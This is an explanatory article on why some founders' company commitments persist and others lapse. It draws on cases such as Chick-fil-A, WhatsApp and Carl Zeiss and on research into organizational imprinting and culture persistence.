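# Why some company commitments outlive their founders: imprinting, identity, memory and incentives

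## What does it mean for a company's commitment to outlive its founder?

Founders often commit their companies to things that neither the law nor the market requires, such as closing one day a week, refusing a kind of revenue or putting safety ahead of output. Some of these commitments last for generations, while others end when the founder leaves, or sooner. Sociologists, economists and management scholars have proposed several explanations for the difference. This has become a practical question for AI companies, some of which still have the founders who made their public promises about safety.

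The American restaurant chain Chick-fil-A closes on Sundays because its founder, S. Truett Cathy, decided in 1946 that it would. The company still explains on its website that Cathy had worked seven days a week in restaurants and wanted employees to have a day to rest and, if they chose, to worship. Occhino (2026), in *Chick-fil-A hit $23.9 billion in sales while closed every Sunday*, reports that Cathy's grandson Andrew, who now runs the company, told a television interviewer he had never calculated how much it loses in sales by closing on Sundays, because reopening the question was "never something that we're entertaining".

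The messaging service WhatsApp dropped its commitment to stay free of ads after its founders left. Jan Koum and Brian Acton disliked advertising and charged users a dollar a year instead. Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" In 2014 they sold the company to Facebook, now Meta, for $22 billion, with an assurance that it would stay free of ads. Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018, after a long dispute over advertising and data sharing, and Meta put ads into WhatsApp in June 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recounts in *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated*.

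### The terms

A *commitment* is an undertaking, stated or practiced, to do something or refrain from it even when that becomes costly. Closing on Sundays and refusing ads are commitments to *restraint*, which means choosing not to build, sell or do something that would be profitable and legal. A *pledge* is a commitment made publicly in words, whether or not anything in the company's working practice enforces it.

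Closing on Sundays is a *routine* at Chick-fil-A, a repeated pattern of work that several people carry out without deciding each time whether to do it. A rule against advertising is harder to turn into a routine, because it gives nobody anything to do and comes up only when someone proposes to break it.

A commitment's *carrier* is whatever keeps it in force once its author is absent. It can be a rule, a job, a group of staff, a document or a reputation. A note taped to a desk is a poor carrier because it reminds only the person who sits there.

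A commitment outlives its founder when someone keeps it after the founder can no longer insist on it. Founders can lose that power before they leave. Koum and Acton gave up the final say when they sold, then spent three or four years inside the company arguing for a rule they could not impose. At Chick-fil-A, control has never left the family. Andrew Cathy, who took over from his father in 2021, describes the Sunday policy as something a private family business can afford. The chain has shown that the rule can survive its founder's departure, but not that it could survive a sale. A commitment can also end while the founders still lead the company, as when the AI company Anthropic changed a safety pledge.

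### Four ways a commitment can end

Open repeal is the easiest to recognize, because the company announces that the old rule no longer applies. Outsiders can then object. Meta more or less did this when it announced in a blog post that it was bringing advertising to WhatsApp.

A commitment can also lapse when the person who made it leaves and nobody takes it up. The successor may not know it exists. In strategy+business' *Does Your Company Keep Its Promises?*, the consultant Elizabeth Doty describes an employee who had taken on a double workload for two years in exchange for a chance at a director's post, and was by then on a third manager, who had probably never heard of the deal. Company-wide promises can lapse in the same way, and not only when a founder leaves. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Goodwill, Changing Priorities, and the Fragility of Stakeholder Commitments*, the law professor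 Caley Petrucci argues that companies often abandon commitments to employees and communities when they are up for sale, when they first list their shares and when governments change. Many do so without disclosing it, and keep the goodwill the commitments earned. Aguirre's *Beyond Profit* says the craft marketplace Etsy, once admired for its social goals, fell apart "both socially and financially" after its stock-market listing. Aguirre blames this less on greedy investors than on business law, which offers such companies no durable way to bind themselves.

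Climate targets make it possible to count how many commitments end silently. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms with emissions-cutting targets due in 2020. Of these, 633 met the target, 88 missed it, and 320, or 31%, never disclosed the outcome. The Finnish airline Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year arrived, and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some silent firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, so not disclosing an outcome does not always mean failure. But among the silent firms whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from the firms' own emissions figures, 63% would have missed. The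 rate does not carry over to founders' rules, because these were corporate targets with set dates, but founders' rules are probably also easy to drop silently.

Gradual reinterpretation changes what a commitment covers without changing its wording. WhatsApp is also an example of this. When the founders sold the company in 2014, they promised users "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". In 2025 a Meta spokesperson said that the new ads, which sit in a separate tab, would not interrupt anyone's chats. The ads fit a narrow reading of the promise but not a reading that takes into account the note on Koum's desk, so they can look like compliance to one person and repeal to another. Acton had said in 2019 that Meta's plan for such ads broke a social compact with users.

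Management scholars call a broader version of this *mission drift*. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, define it as a mismatch that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they believe is central and distinctive about it. A common example is microfinance, or lending to poor people. Lenders make larger loans and gradually come to serve wealthier clients than the ones they set out to help, though no single loan breaks the mission. Grimes and colleagues trace drift to competing values in and around an organization. They expect it to reach the core of the business when leaders depend heavily on outsiders for money, and also when leaders have so much to spare that they experiment freely. They illustrate this theory with cases but do not test it.

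They also argue that drift isn't always a failure, because organizations have to adapt to survive. That seems true of commitments too. In 2017, Chick-fil-A opened on a Sunday to feed travelers stranded by a power cut at Atlanta's airport, and it would be odd to say this ended the founder's rule of closing on Sundays. A workable test of whether a commitment has survived reinterpretation is whether it still forbids anything the company wants to do.

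Finally, the words may survive after the practice has gone. Researchers call a gap between policy and practice *decoupling*, which Bromley and Powell review in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). The company still publishes the commitment and may celebrate it, and its managers may sincerely deny having dropped it. Grimes and colleagues cite the airline JetBlue, which described its mission as "bringing humanity back to air travel" while the public saw it as consistently mistreating passengers. Decoupling may also have happened at DuPont, a chemical company whose safety culture dates from its founding in 1802 and whose workers died at its La Porte plant in 2014.

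### Why costly conduct is the test

A company can keep publishing a commitment that no longer affects its conduct, so its statements cannot show whether the commitment still works. Good conduct in easy times cannot show this either, because the company might have behaved the same way without any promise.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) worked through this problem for treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that states may mostly comply with their treaties, despite little enforcement, because they tend to choose treaties they can keep. Other scholars had taken the same compliance as evidence that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compared this inference to that of a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She finds few mistakes in either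 and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have picked easier music.

Downs and colleagues look at an agreement's *depth*, or how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. In their model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs, deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the treaty's benefits. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 percent.

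A founder's rule may last eighty years because it is deeply rooted in the company, or because it has been easy to keep. Climate pledges show this kind of selection. Bolton and Kacperczyk, in *Firm Commitments*, found that the companies that commit to cutting emissions, and those that commit to the largest cuts, tend to have lower emissions already, although they do go on to reduce them.

Closing on Sundays probably cost little in 1946, when many businesses closed that day. In 2019 analysts put the loss at $1.2 billion a year or more, and Occhino calculates an upper limit of nearly $4 billion based on 2025 sales. The real figure is surely lower, because some Sunday customers come on Saturday or Monday instead, a guaranteed day off appeals to staff, and industry observers have long argued that scarcity brings in customers on the other six days. The policy may even pay for itself. The Sunday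 rule is therefore good evidence that a commitment can outlive its founder, but weaker evidence that it can do so against the company's financial interest. The financial incentive to drop WhatsApp's rule against ads was stronger, because the tab that now carries them has 1.5 billion daily users by Meta's count.

Outsiders do not reliably penalize a company for breaking a promise. Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 firms that missed their 2020 climate targets, and detected no significant stock market reaction. Yet announcing the targets had improved the firms' press coverage and environmental ratings.

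*The Power and Peril of CEO Promises*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a study of more than 69,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Each additional broken promise raised the odds of the chief executive's dismissal by about 22 percent. Those promises looked ahead 11.5 months on average, so most came due while the person who made them still held the job. A founder's commitment, by contrast, usually has no due date, and once the founder is gone, only a successor who never made the commitment can be dismissed for breaking it.

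### Promises that fail without bad intent

In *Commitments, Disrupted*, Doty and Kouchaki (2015) describe *commitment drift*, in which a company forgets or breaks its promises under the pressure of targets, deadlines and constant change. They argue that greed, the obvious explanation, leaves out much of what goes wrong. Earlier research had blamed either bad individuals or bad surroundings that lead ordinary people astray. Doty and Kouchaki add weak commitments, which are too unclear or ambiguous to hold anyone to, and "disconnected dots", their term for a failure to coordinate between the parts of a company that must work together to keep a promise.

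Either cause can lead a company to break a commitment without anyone intending to. In her article for strategy+business, Doty describes a company that missed a promised launch date because one department had given low priority to a component the product needed. The department did not know a promise depended on it, and the product manager found out just before the launch.

Doty and Kouchaki drew on an 18-month study of a Fortune 500 company, where they tried out an employee survey and a scorecard for tracking commitments. The company's chief executive had made keeping promises an explicit business strategy, so it is a good place to look for failures that do not come from ill will at the top. But a single willing company cannot show how common such failures are compared with those caused by greed. Weak wording can also be self-serving. In the study of earnings calls, chief executives facing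 uncertainty made vaguer promises, which left them more room to claim that they had delivered.

Both problems are likely to get worse when a founder leaves. While still there, the founder can explain what a vague phrase was supposed to mean and overrule a department that has forgotten it, but a successor has only the phrase to work from.

### Six explanations

Scholars have proposed six main explanations of why some commitments survive this and others do not:

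- Founding imprints: a company acquires certain features in a short formative period and keeps them after the conditions that produced them have changed.
- The routinization of charisma, a term from the sociologist Max Weber: people who once obeyed an exceptional founder come to obey rules, offices or traditions instead.
- Staff selection: people who fit a company's ways apply, get jobs there and stay, while others leave, so that the workforce itself carries the commitment.
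- Organizational memory: a commitment lasts while the company retains, in its people, files, routines and equipment, the knowledge of what it decided and why.
- Organizational identity: members keep a commitment because breaking it would contradict their shared answer to what is central, distinctive and lasting about the company.
- Time inconsistency: a plan that was best for a leader to announce stops being best for the same leader when the time comes to carry it out, so that even a sincere promise may fail.

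Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Cathy set the Sunday-closing rule when he opened his first restaurant, the company still tells the story, the free day attracts a certain kind of employee, and the family has no outside shareholders demanding a seventh day of sales. Any one of these might have been enough to preserve the rule, or all of them might have been necessary. Researchers can't tell which from one company. They need to compare many, including some that began with different rules and some that lost their founders early.

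## How do founders shape a company in ways that last?

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organizations founded in one period tend to be structured differently from those founded in another, and that the difference can last for decades. As Schreyögg and Sydow (2011) summarize his explanation in *Organizational Path Dependence*, founders draw on the politics, culture and economy of their day, often without noticing, and some of what they borrow stays in the organization long afterwards. Later scholars called this *imprinting*, after the way a newly hatched gosling starts following the first moving thing it sees and keeps following it.

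By 2013 the research on imprinting had become scattered, and Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed it and proposed a definition, which Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) break into parts in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*. An organization goes through a short *sensitive period*, when it is unusually open to influence. During this time it takes on features that reflect its surroundings, and it then keeps them even though those surroundings change considerably.

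The last condition is the hardest to meet. Chick-fil-A's Sunday closing takes an imprint to explain today, but it didn't in 1946, when many other businesses also closed on Sundays.

Most imprints are not commitments. Researchers have mainly studied how structures, strategies, business models and job descriptions persist. A company may keep these simply because they work, so they provide only indirect evidence about promises.

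### Imprinting, path dependence and inertia

Old features can also survive for reasons other than imprinting. Schreyögg and Sydow distinguish imprinting from several of these, including *path dependence*, which researchers often equate with imprinting.

In path dependence, an early choice matters because of what it sets off. At first an organization has many options, though its history already narrows them somewhat. Then a decision, perhaps a minor one, starts a process that reinforces itself, and the alternatives become steadily less attractive. Eventually the organization may have no practical way out, even when something better comes along. The QWERTY keyboard is an extreme example from technology. Schreyögg and Sydow describe four processes that can have this effect:

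- People coordinate more easily when everyone follows the same rule.
- Practices that fit together bring extra benefits, so changing one of them spoils the others.
- People get better at what they do repeatedly, which makes it costly to start again with something else.
- People adopt what they expect everyone else to adopt.

An imprint, by contrast, is a more or less finished pattern from the start. In principle, someone who knew the founding well could predict it, whereas nobody can predict a path from its first step. *Structural inertia* is the general rigidity of established organizations. A company needs routines to perform reliably, but those routines, wherever they came from, then slow down any change.

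Chick-fil-A's Sunday closing could be an example of imprinting, path dependence or inertia. It is an imprint if the chain closes because Cathy built the business that way in 1946. It is path dependence if the chain closes because of advantages that have built up since, such as staff who took the job expecting Sundays off and customers who have learned to come on Saturday. The rule would then be in danger if those advantages disappeared, even if the family still revered Cathy. It is inertia if nobody has had a strong enough reason to reopen the question.

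Path dependence probably protects practices better than it protects refusals, since nobody becomes more skilled at not selling advertising.

Schreyögg and Sydow also complain that it remains "quite unclear" why an imprint keeps its influence after the founding. The objection is fair, because calling a feature an imprint means that it began early and lasted, without explaining why it lasted. The best answers come from historical studies of single organizations.

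### How the Paris Opera survived the Revolution

In Stinchcombe's account, founders mostly pass on what their period gives them. The sociologist Victoria Johnson gives them a larger role. In *Backstage at the Revolution*, she argues that the royal opera's founding in 1669 explains why French revolutionaries who wanted to destroy privilege spared it.

That June, Louis XIV gave the poet Pierre Perrin permission to found an opera. The king's letter, which the Paris Opera has published in English, allows Perrin to set up an "Academy" to perform works in public, in French verse, "similar to those of Italy". The new institution combined two existing forms, a royal academy with a monopoly and a public theater. No other organization had this combination, according to a Times Higher Education review of the book *Backstage at the Revolution*. The king had given Perrin twelve years, but his time as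 director ended in 1672, according to the Paris Opera's history of its founder. The form he had put together outlasted him by more than a century.

Some leaders of the French Revolution regarded the Paris Opera as a national treasure and a French achievement, though they could have seen it as a symbol of the old order. Johnson attributes this view to the identity the Opera acquired at its founding. Ravel notes in *Review of Backstage at the Revolution* that the Opera recovered most of its pre-1789 privileges under Napoleon.

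Favero and colleagues conclude from Johnson's work that founders select and combine elements of their surroundings, so the same period can produce different organizations. They also conclude that powerful outsiders influence the selection. Perrin could not have opened without the king, and the people who supply a company's money or license usually influence a founder's plans before the company adopts them.

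The historians Matthias Kipping and Behlül Üsdiken object that Johnson applies modern ideas such as "stakeholder power" to the seventeenth century. They also complain that scholars of imprinting look back from the present to a simplified past and take little interest in what happened in between. For the Opera, the period in between matters because the monarchy that granted Perrin's privilege stayed in power for another 120 years, and for most of that time the surroundings that had produced the Opera's form were still there to support it. Only the Revolution really tested the imprint. Moreover, the part that survived was an advantage the Opera had every reason to keep.

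### Two ways of making a microscope

Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, follows the intervening years much more closely, at the German optical company Carl Zeiss from 1846 to 1990. Becker made six trips to the archives of Zeiss and its sister company, the Schott glassworks, and consulted several hundred internal documents.

Becker traces much of the company's later character to two *blueprints*, or working models of how to do a task. One was to make every part with high precision. Carl Zeiss, who opened his workshop in Jena in 1846, cared so much about precision that he complained that the questions in his optician's license examination lacked mathematical accuracy. The other was to design instruments by scientific calculation, at a time when lens makers relied on trial and error.

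Zeiss held the second of these ideas for two decades before anyone could carry it out, because the necessary optical theory did not exist. In 1850 he asked a local mathematician to develop one, but the mathematician died in 1854 without succeeding. In 1865 Zeiss tried again with Ernst Abbe, a physicist at the University of Jena. Abbe joined the firm the next year, and by 1872 he had a theory that let him redesign its entire line of microscope objectives, the lenses nearest the specimen. Abbe became a co-owner in 1876 and began leading the firm when Zeiss died in 1888.

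Neither man started with a plan for organizing a company. Earlier researchers had looked mostly at founders' ideas about management, such as how to hire and control employees. Becker found that ideas about how to make a microscope could also determine which departments, jobs and kinds of staff a company had a century later.

### How the blueprints became part of the company

Becker identifies four mechanisms: early decisions, teaching, role modeling and formalized rules.

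The most important early decisions concerned the division of labor. Until the early 1870s each craftsman at Zeiss built a complete instrument. By 1889 the firm had grown from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350 and had to divide the work. Zeiss and Abbe did this according to their blueprints, separating design from manufacturing and creating specialist jobs in calculation, technical drawing and measurement. Abbe did all the calculations and drawings himself at first, then gradually handed them over to specialists, whom he grouped into offices. Later managers kept and extended this division, so that the two calculation offices of 1899 had become five by 1943.

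The blueprints also guided hiring and the choice of products. Zeiss needed unusually skilled workers and paid them much more than other optical workshops did. Abbe's successor, Siegfried Czapski, explained that the firm chose new products less for their expected profit than for the chance to use and develop its scientific skills.

Zeiss and Abbe both taught their methods in person, and strictly. In about 1885 Zeiss inspected some microscope stands on his daily round, had the worker carry them to the anvil and smashed them one after another with a hammer. The worker left the firm. Abbe questioned a young colleague, Max Fischer, for two hours a day for two years about every task and even individual letters. He stopped abruptly once he was convinced that Fischer would handle business as Abbe himself would. According to a document in the archive, Fischer knew exactly what Abbe would have approved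 of, even in new situations.

That kind of training gives a successor more than a phrase to work from. Fischer could draw on thirteen years of working with Abbe. But such knowledge lasts only as long as the person who has it, unless that person trains someone else equally well.

Abbe also taught by example, sometimes without meaning to. He worked on research, manufacturing and commercial matters, and would not add a layer of managers beneath him. The next generation of leaders copied this. One of them, Rudolf Straubel, explained his own involvement in many functions by saying "that is Abbe's spirit". Department heads at Zeiss still had unusually broad jobs after 1945. This breadth came from the way Abbe chose to work and, as Becker points out, did not follow from the content of either blueprint. This suggests that companies can inherit a founder's habits as well as principles.

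Abbe wrote the formal rules in the 1890s, after practicing science-based design for two decades, and said he was making permanent what the firm already did informally. A pledge is usually written before the practice it describes, which may never follow.

### Rebuilding Zeiss after 1945

The Second World War severely tested all this. The firm's patent documents and technical drawings disappeared, and it lost many of its employees. American troops reached Jena in April 1945, but the city was to become part of the Soviet zone. Before leaving, the troops moved 77 of the firm's most important staff to the American zone, and these employees started a second Zeiss firm from scratch in Oberkochen.

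The new firm soon resembled the old one. Its managers set up calculation offices, development offices (the new name for the drawing offices) and a central measurement department, which a former head of research said followed "the Jena template". Department heads were again responsible for their products from research to sales, an arrangement that lasted in principle until 1966. When the firm resumed making eyeglasses, it trained new employees to the strictest standards of precision, even though the postwar shortages would have excused lower ones.

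In Jena, East German managers also chose to have calculation and development offices. Becker cites Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander's finding that, four decades after the split, the two firms still patented in the same technology classes. The correlation was 0.93, even though one operated in a market economy and the other in a planned one.

The drawings and patents were gone, so they cannot have carried these features to Oberkochen. The simplest explanation is that the 77, senior staff who knew the Jena firm from the inside, rebuilt what they knew. Zeiss is good evidence that an imprint can survive the loss of documents, but not that it can survive the loss of the people who learned it. Two firms that start with the same skills and products will probably go on inventing similar things, so the patent correlation is less surprising than it looks. A comparison with an unrelated optical company would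 help show how much of the similarity goes back to Abbe.

Some features did fade. Abbe's firm had left research to its product departments, but between the wars it began to move some of this work into separate units. In 1946 the managers in Jena created a central research department. Abbe's rules also required a scientist on the top management team, but the East German firm no longer had one in its last years.

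### What the foundation added

Abbe also changed who owned the company. In 1889 he created the Carl Zeiss Foundation (*Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung*), and in 1891 he transferred the firm to it. He had first wanted to give his shares to the University of Jena, but this failed for legal reasons, according to the foundation's timeline. Demel's *In Good Company?* describes how Abbe built his personal values into the foundation's structure and persuaded his partners that a successful company could operate best without personal owners.

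The foundation's 1889 charter had only 17 paragraphs. Abbe drafted the 1896 statutes with help from the jurist Eduard Rosenthal. They had 122 paragraphs, and he gave every employee a copy, according to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Statute*. He also wrote a 58-page commentary explaining his reasons. The statutes required at least one scientific expert on the management board. They restricted the firm to optics, glass, instruments and related industries with a close link between technology and science, and "permanently excluded" other kinds of business, even as investments. Employees gained paid vacation, sick pay, profit-sharing, pensions and, from 1900, an eight-hour day, according to ZEISS's *Ernst Abbe*.

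These rules had legal force, but managers also felt bound by them. In 1903 Czapski told workers that the firm had to do what Abbe had put on paper "independently of whether we like it or not". In 1933 the Nazi administration ordered Zeiss to replace the foundation's representative with a loyalist and to rewrite the statutes. The managers filed a formal complaint, even though a local party leader had threatened them with a concentration camp. The foundation survived with parts of its statutes altered, and it reversed these changes as soon as the regime fell. In 1947 employees in Jena petitioned against a state takeover of the firm and helped block a first attempt, but the state nationalized it the following year.

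If we judge commitment by what people will risk or give up for it, the 1933 complaint is the best evidence in Zeiss's history that people there meant to keep Abbe's rules. Those who complained were also defending their own independence, and the 1947 petitioners were also defending their pensions and working conditions. But one strength of Abbe's design may be that it gave so many people a personal reason to defend it.

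The present statutes still let the foundation amend a provision only if changed conditions make it impossible or impractical to maintain, or if keeping it would plainly defeat the founder's intentions (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024). The foundation must give written reasons and get a state supervisor's approval. Any employee of the companies, or any of the founder's descendants in Germany to the third generation, can then challenge the change in court. Nobody may alter certain sections, including the one that states the foundation's purposes and those that govern amendments.

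The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung may sell its shares in Zeiss or Schott only if a threat to the survival of one of the companies makes it necessary. Even then, both deciding bodies must agree unanimously, and the proceeds go to the companies. This removes most of the temptation that WhatsApp's founders faced, because the people with the power to sell would not get the money. The foundation still owns both companies outright and received €80 million in dividends from them in the 2024/25 financial year.

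Even so, the foundation thoroughly rewrote its statutes in 2003, when it turned the businesses into separate stock companies. The statutes now have 33 paragraphs instead of 122. Abbe limited the firm to fields that link technology and science, but the current text only requires the companies to work "primarily" in such fields. The foundation describes the reform as faithful to Abbe's original goals, and it may well be, but the word "primarily" gives managers more freedom than Abbe did.

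### Why Zeiss may be an easy case

Becker chose Zeiss because it was an extreme case, in which the founders' influence was strong and easy to see. Such a case is useful for studying how imprinting can work, but it cannot show how often it does. Other founders have surely taught, set an example and written rules without lasting effect. Becker also warns that archives may be biased, because employees decided what to write down and keep.

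A larger difficulty in applying the Zeiss findings to restraint is that the practices that lasted also helped the company sell instruments. In 1925 Albert Einstein judged that Zeiss was the only firm able to make a gyroscope accurate enough for one design, and in the 1970s both Zeiss firms were leading suppliers of lenses for making computer chips. Buenstorf and Murmann (2005), in *Ernst Abbe's scientific management*, read the statutes as a guide to keeping a science-based firm competitive. A manager who had never heard of Abbe would still have had good reasons to keep the calculation offices. Managers rarely have such reasons for restraint, since it costs money and the benefits often go to other people.

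Some of Zeiss's practices were costly. Abbe insisted on precision even for military customers, who cared more about price and ease of transport. The labor provisions must have been expensive when few competitors offered anything similar. But by the foundation's account, German labor law adopted similar principles about half a century later, so keeping the provisions has presumably cost much less since then. The restriction on entering other industries mostly just limited the company, and it is the one that was later loosened.

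The rule against selling shares is the best counterexample. It forbids something legal and potentially very lucrative, yet it has outlived Abbe by more than a century. It was protected mainly because Abbe had put the shares where no individual could profit from selling them, though teaching and role modeling may also have helped.

### Later imprints

Abbe joined Zeiss twenty years after it opened, so he was not strictly a founder. Becker treats the company's change from craft work to scientific design as a second sensitive period, when it was open to new imprints. This fits Marquis and Tilcsik's view that such periods can occur at any major transition. People who join later can therefore leave their own imprints, and a founder's imprint may have to survive several sensitive periods.

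Favero and colleagues note that an old imprint may persist at such a time, sometimes with a new function, or become more deeply established. It may also decay, for instance after a change of management or a run of poor results, or combine with a newer imprint into something different. Later leaders can deliberately rework it by changing the story they tell about the company's past. Crises can also alter imprints. Havet-Laurent, Hussler and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the imprint of a crisis*, found that COVID-19 left its own mark on performing arts organizations, partly through what they call re-imprinting "by subtraction".

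The idea of repeated sensitive periods makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. Almost any company has been through an upheaval that a historian could later call a sensitive period. In 1945 the Zeiss staff in Oberkochen had a new site, a new political system and no drawings, which should have made the firm as open to new influences as it would ever be, but they copied the firm they had left. Under imprinting theory, a sale, a stock-market listing or a change of leader is a risky time for a founder's commitments, but the theory cannot yet predict which commitments will survive.

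## Does a company's founding culture persist after the founder leaves?

Zeiss is a single company, so it can't show how often a founding culture lasts. To find out, researchers have scored the culture of thousands of listed companies, interviewed founders in Silicon Valley and tracked start-ups whose founders died. They found a good deal of persistence, but none measured whether a company kept a particular promise.

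### Scoring culture from what executives say

In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues measured company culture from transcripts of earnings calls, using only the part where executives answer questions, which is harder to script than the opening presentation. A machine-learning method built lists of words associated with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, and a company's culture score for each year reflects how much its executives used those words. A "strong" culture in this research means a high score. The scores cover 6,917 companies from 2002 to 2021.

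To see whether the scores last, Li and colleagues sorted the companies by score into four equal groups each year and followed each group for a decade. Over that time, the top group's average fell from 23.0 to 20.1 and the bottom group's rose from 8.8 to 12.0. The gap shrank by about 43%, mostly in the first few years. Some shrinkage is inevitable with any noisy measure, because an extreme score in one year is often partly due to chance.

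Large, lasting changes were rare. In slides for a May 2026 conference, Li and colleagues counted companies that moved at least five places on a twenty-step ranking and did not move back for at least three years. In the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, they found 59 such rises and 57 such falls in two decades.

### What the 86 percent is a share of

Li and colleagues then used *variance decomposition* to work out what the differences between scores depend on. Suppose one company scores about 20 every year, whoever runs it, and another scores about 10. You could then predict a score well from the company alone. If scores instead jumped whenever a new chief executive arrived, knowing who was in charge would be more useful. The method assigns a fixed contribution to each company, chief executive and year, and calculates how much of the overall spread in scores each set of contributions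 accounts for.

For this analysis Li and colleagues needed records of who had led each company, which limited them to 2,587 companies in the S&P 1500. Their model explained about three-quarters of the variation in culture scores. Differences between companies accounted for 86% of that explained variation, differences between chief executives for 13%, and differences between years for 1%. By the same method, companies accounted for 63% of the explained variation in sales and 54% in capital spending, so culture appears to depend more on the company than most business decisions do.

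The effects of companies and their leaders are hard to separate, however, because most chief executives in the sample led only one company and many companies had only one chief executive. Taken alone, chief executives explain 60% of the variation and companies 61%. Li and colleagues therefore looked at 122 companies connected by 117 chief executives who had led more than one of them. In this group, companies accounted for 95% of the explained variation and chief executives for 1%. This is better evidence that leaders do not usually bring a culture with them, but people who run a second large company are unusual, and probably few of them are founders.

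The 86% includes the effect of anything about a company that stayed the same between 2002 and 2021, such as its industry, location or business model, so it also does not measure the founder's influence. Lin (2026), the paper's discussant, gave the example of a heavily regulated company that seems to have a cautious culture because it must comply with strict rules. Industry matters, but it does not account for most of the result. When Li and colleagues left out the company and chief executive contributions, industry, year and basic financial characteristics together explained only 32% of the variation.

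The evidence on founders themselves is weaker. Li and colleagues found higher early scores at companies whose founders had grown up in racially diverse counties or had surnames from countries where people tend to be uncomfortable with uncertainty. Scores were lower at companies whose founders began their careers in a recession. But these traits and the companies' financial characteristics together explained only about 14% of the variation in early scores. Lin also doubted the surname measure, because people who dislike uncertainty are less likely to start companies, so those who do may not be typical of people with their ancestry.

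### From the stock-market listing onward

To get closer to the founding, Li and colleagues compared the scores of 1,236 companies in the year they went public, which was 2002 or later, with their scores in later years. With industry, size, age and other characteristics held constant, a difference of one standard deviation at listing predicted a difference of 0.452 standard deviations afterwards. A company that was well above average when it listed therefore tended to stay above average, but by a little less than half as much. None of the other characteristics they measured predicted later culture nearly as well.

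A company can list long after its founding, and the typical company in Li and colleagues' data was nine years old when it listed. When the researchers kept only companies that had listed within ten years of their founding, the link was somewhat weaker but still clear.

They then removed the years in which a founder was still chief executive or on the board. Early culture still predicted later culture, but its influence now faded with time. By their estimates, it lost roughly a third of its strength between the first and the fifteenth year after listing. In the full sample, the decline was too small to distinguish from zero. A founder who stays may therefore help maintain a culture that would otherwise slowly weaken.

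But this test probably missed many founders. Li and colleagues identified founders by hand, and only for companies that had been in the S&P 1500, which many newly listed companies never join. Removing the founders they identified cut the yearly observations by only a tenth, from 6,670 to 6,011. Yet only about 40% of founders leave before their companies list, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*. Founders who were still there may therefore explain some of the persistence in the "founder-absent" sample.

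Li and colleagues also examined 193 cases in which a non-founder replaced a founder as chief executive. They found no significant change in culture over the next three years. When one non-founder replaced another, the culture score shifted for two years and then returned to its earlier level. They suggest that founders may deliberately choose successors who fit the culture.

Three years is a short time to judge whether a founder's legacy lasts. WhatsApp introduced ads seven years after the second of its founders left, so a study with a three-year window would have counted its no-ads rule as having lasted.

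### Matching leaders and staff to the culture

Li and colleagues looked for signs of staff selection in 2,942 changes of chief executive, again using surnames to estimate attitudes toward uncertainty. Companies with higher culture scores tended to appoint people whose surnames came from uncertainty-averse countries. The link is statistically significant but tiny, and their model explains less than 1% of the variation in the surname measure among new chief executives.

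They also looked at cases where a chief executive died, fell ill or retired and the successor's surname suggested a different attitude from the predecessor's. They sorted the surname scores into four bands. The successor's chance of leaving within three years rose by about two percentage points for each band of difference between the two.

Li and colleagues studied the LinkedIn histories of 1.8 million immigrants at 3,538 companies. They estimated each person's values from surveys in the country where that person had gone to university. Employees whose estimated values were closer to the company's culture were less likely to leave, as attraction-selection-attrition theory predicts. National averages are a poor measure of an individual's values, but such errors would normally hide a real pattern rather than create a false one.

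Companies also seem to influence the people who lead them. In another sample, of executives who left to become chief executive of a different company, those from companies with high culture scores tended to improve product-quality ratings at the new company. A company may therefore keep its culture partly by choosing suitable leaders and partly by influencing them once they arrive.

### Does a lasting score show that a company kept its promises?

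A stable score for "integrity" or "quality" shows only that executives continued to talk about these things. The company may still have broken particular promises when keeping them was expensive. Lin made a related objection, describing earnings calls as public relations events and asking whether executives do what they say.

Li and colleagues partly answered this objection by repeating the analysis with about four million employee reviews from Glassdoor. Companies accounted for 93% of the explained variation. Lin noted that reviews have their own biases, since angry former employees write some of them and personnel departments encourage others. Still, employees have little reason to copy the way their executives talk to investors, so a habitual style of answering questions is unlikely to explain the whole result.

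Earnings calls and Glassdoor reviews are not interchangeable, however. In *Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI*, Li, Mai and colleagues compared analysts' reports, call transcripts and employee reviews, and found that groups assess corporate culture differently, in line with their roles and economic incentives. Neither source records whether the company kept its commitments.

The best reason for doubt comes from Li and colleagues' own checks. They looked at 190 cases of accounting fraud in which the American securities regulator had taken action, and found no significant change in culture scores after the fraud came to light. They count this as evidence that culture is stable, but it could also mean that executives talk about their values in much the same way whether or not their company has been deceiving investors. If so, the score would be a poor way to detect broken promises.

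Integrity, the value closest to promise-keeping, is the hardest of the five values to predict. In the slides by Li and colleagues, the model explains 53% of the variation in integrity scores, compared with 75% for innovation. Chief executives account for 19% of the explained variation in integrity scores, a larger share than for any of the other four values.

The measure is probably least informative about promises not to do something. Executives on an earnings call mostly discuss what the company is doing, so a company could drop a rule against selling something without any change in how often its executives mention teamwork. A direct test would list what founders had promised and check each promise years later, much as Jiang and colleagues did with climate targets.

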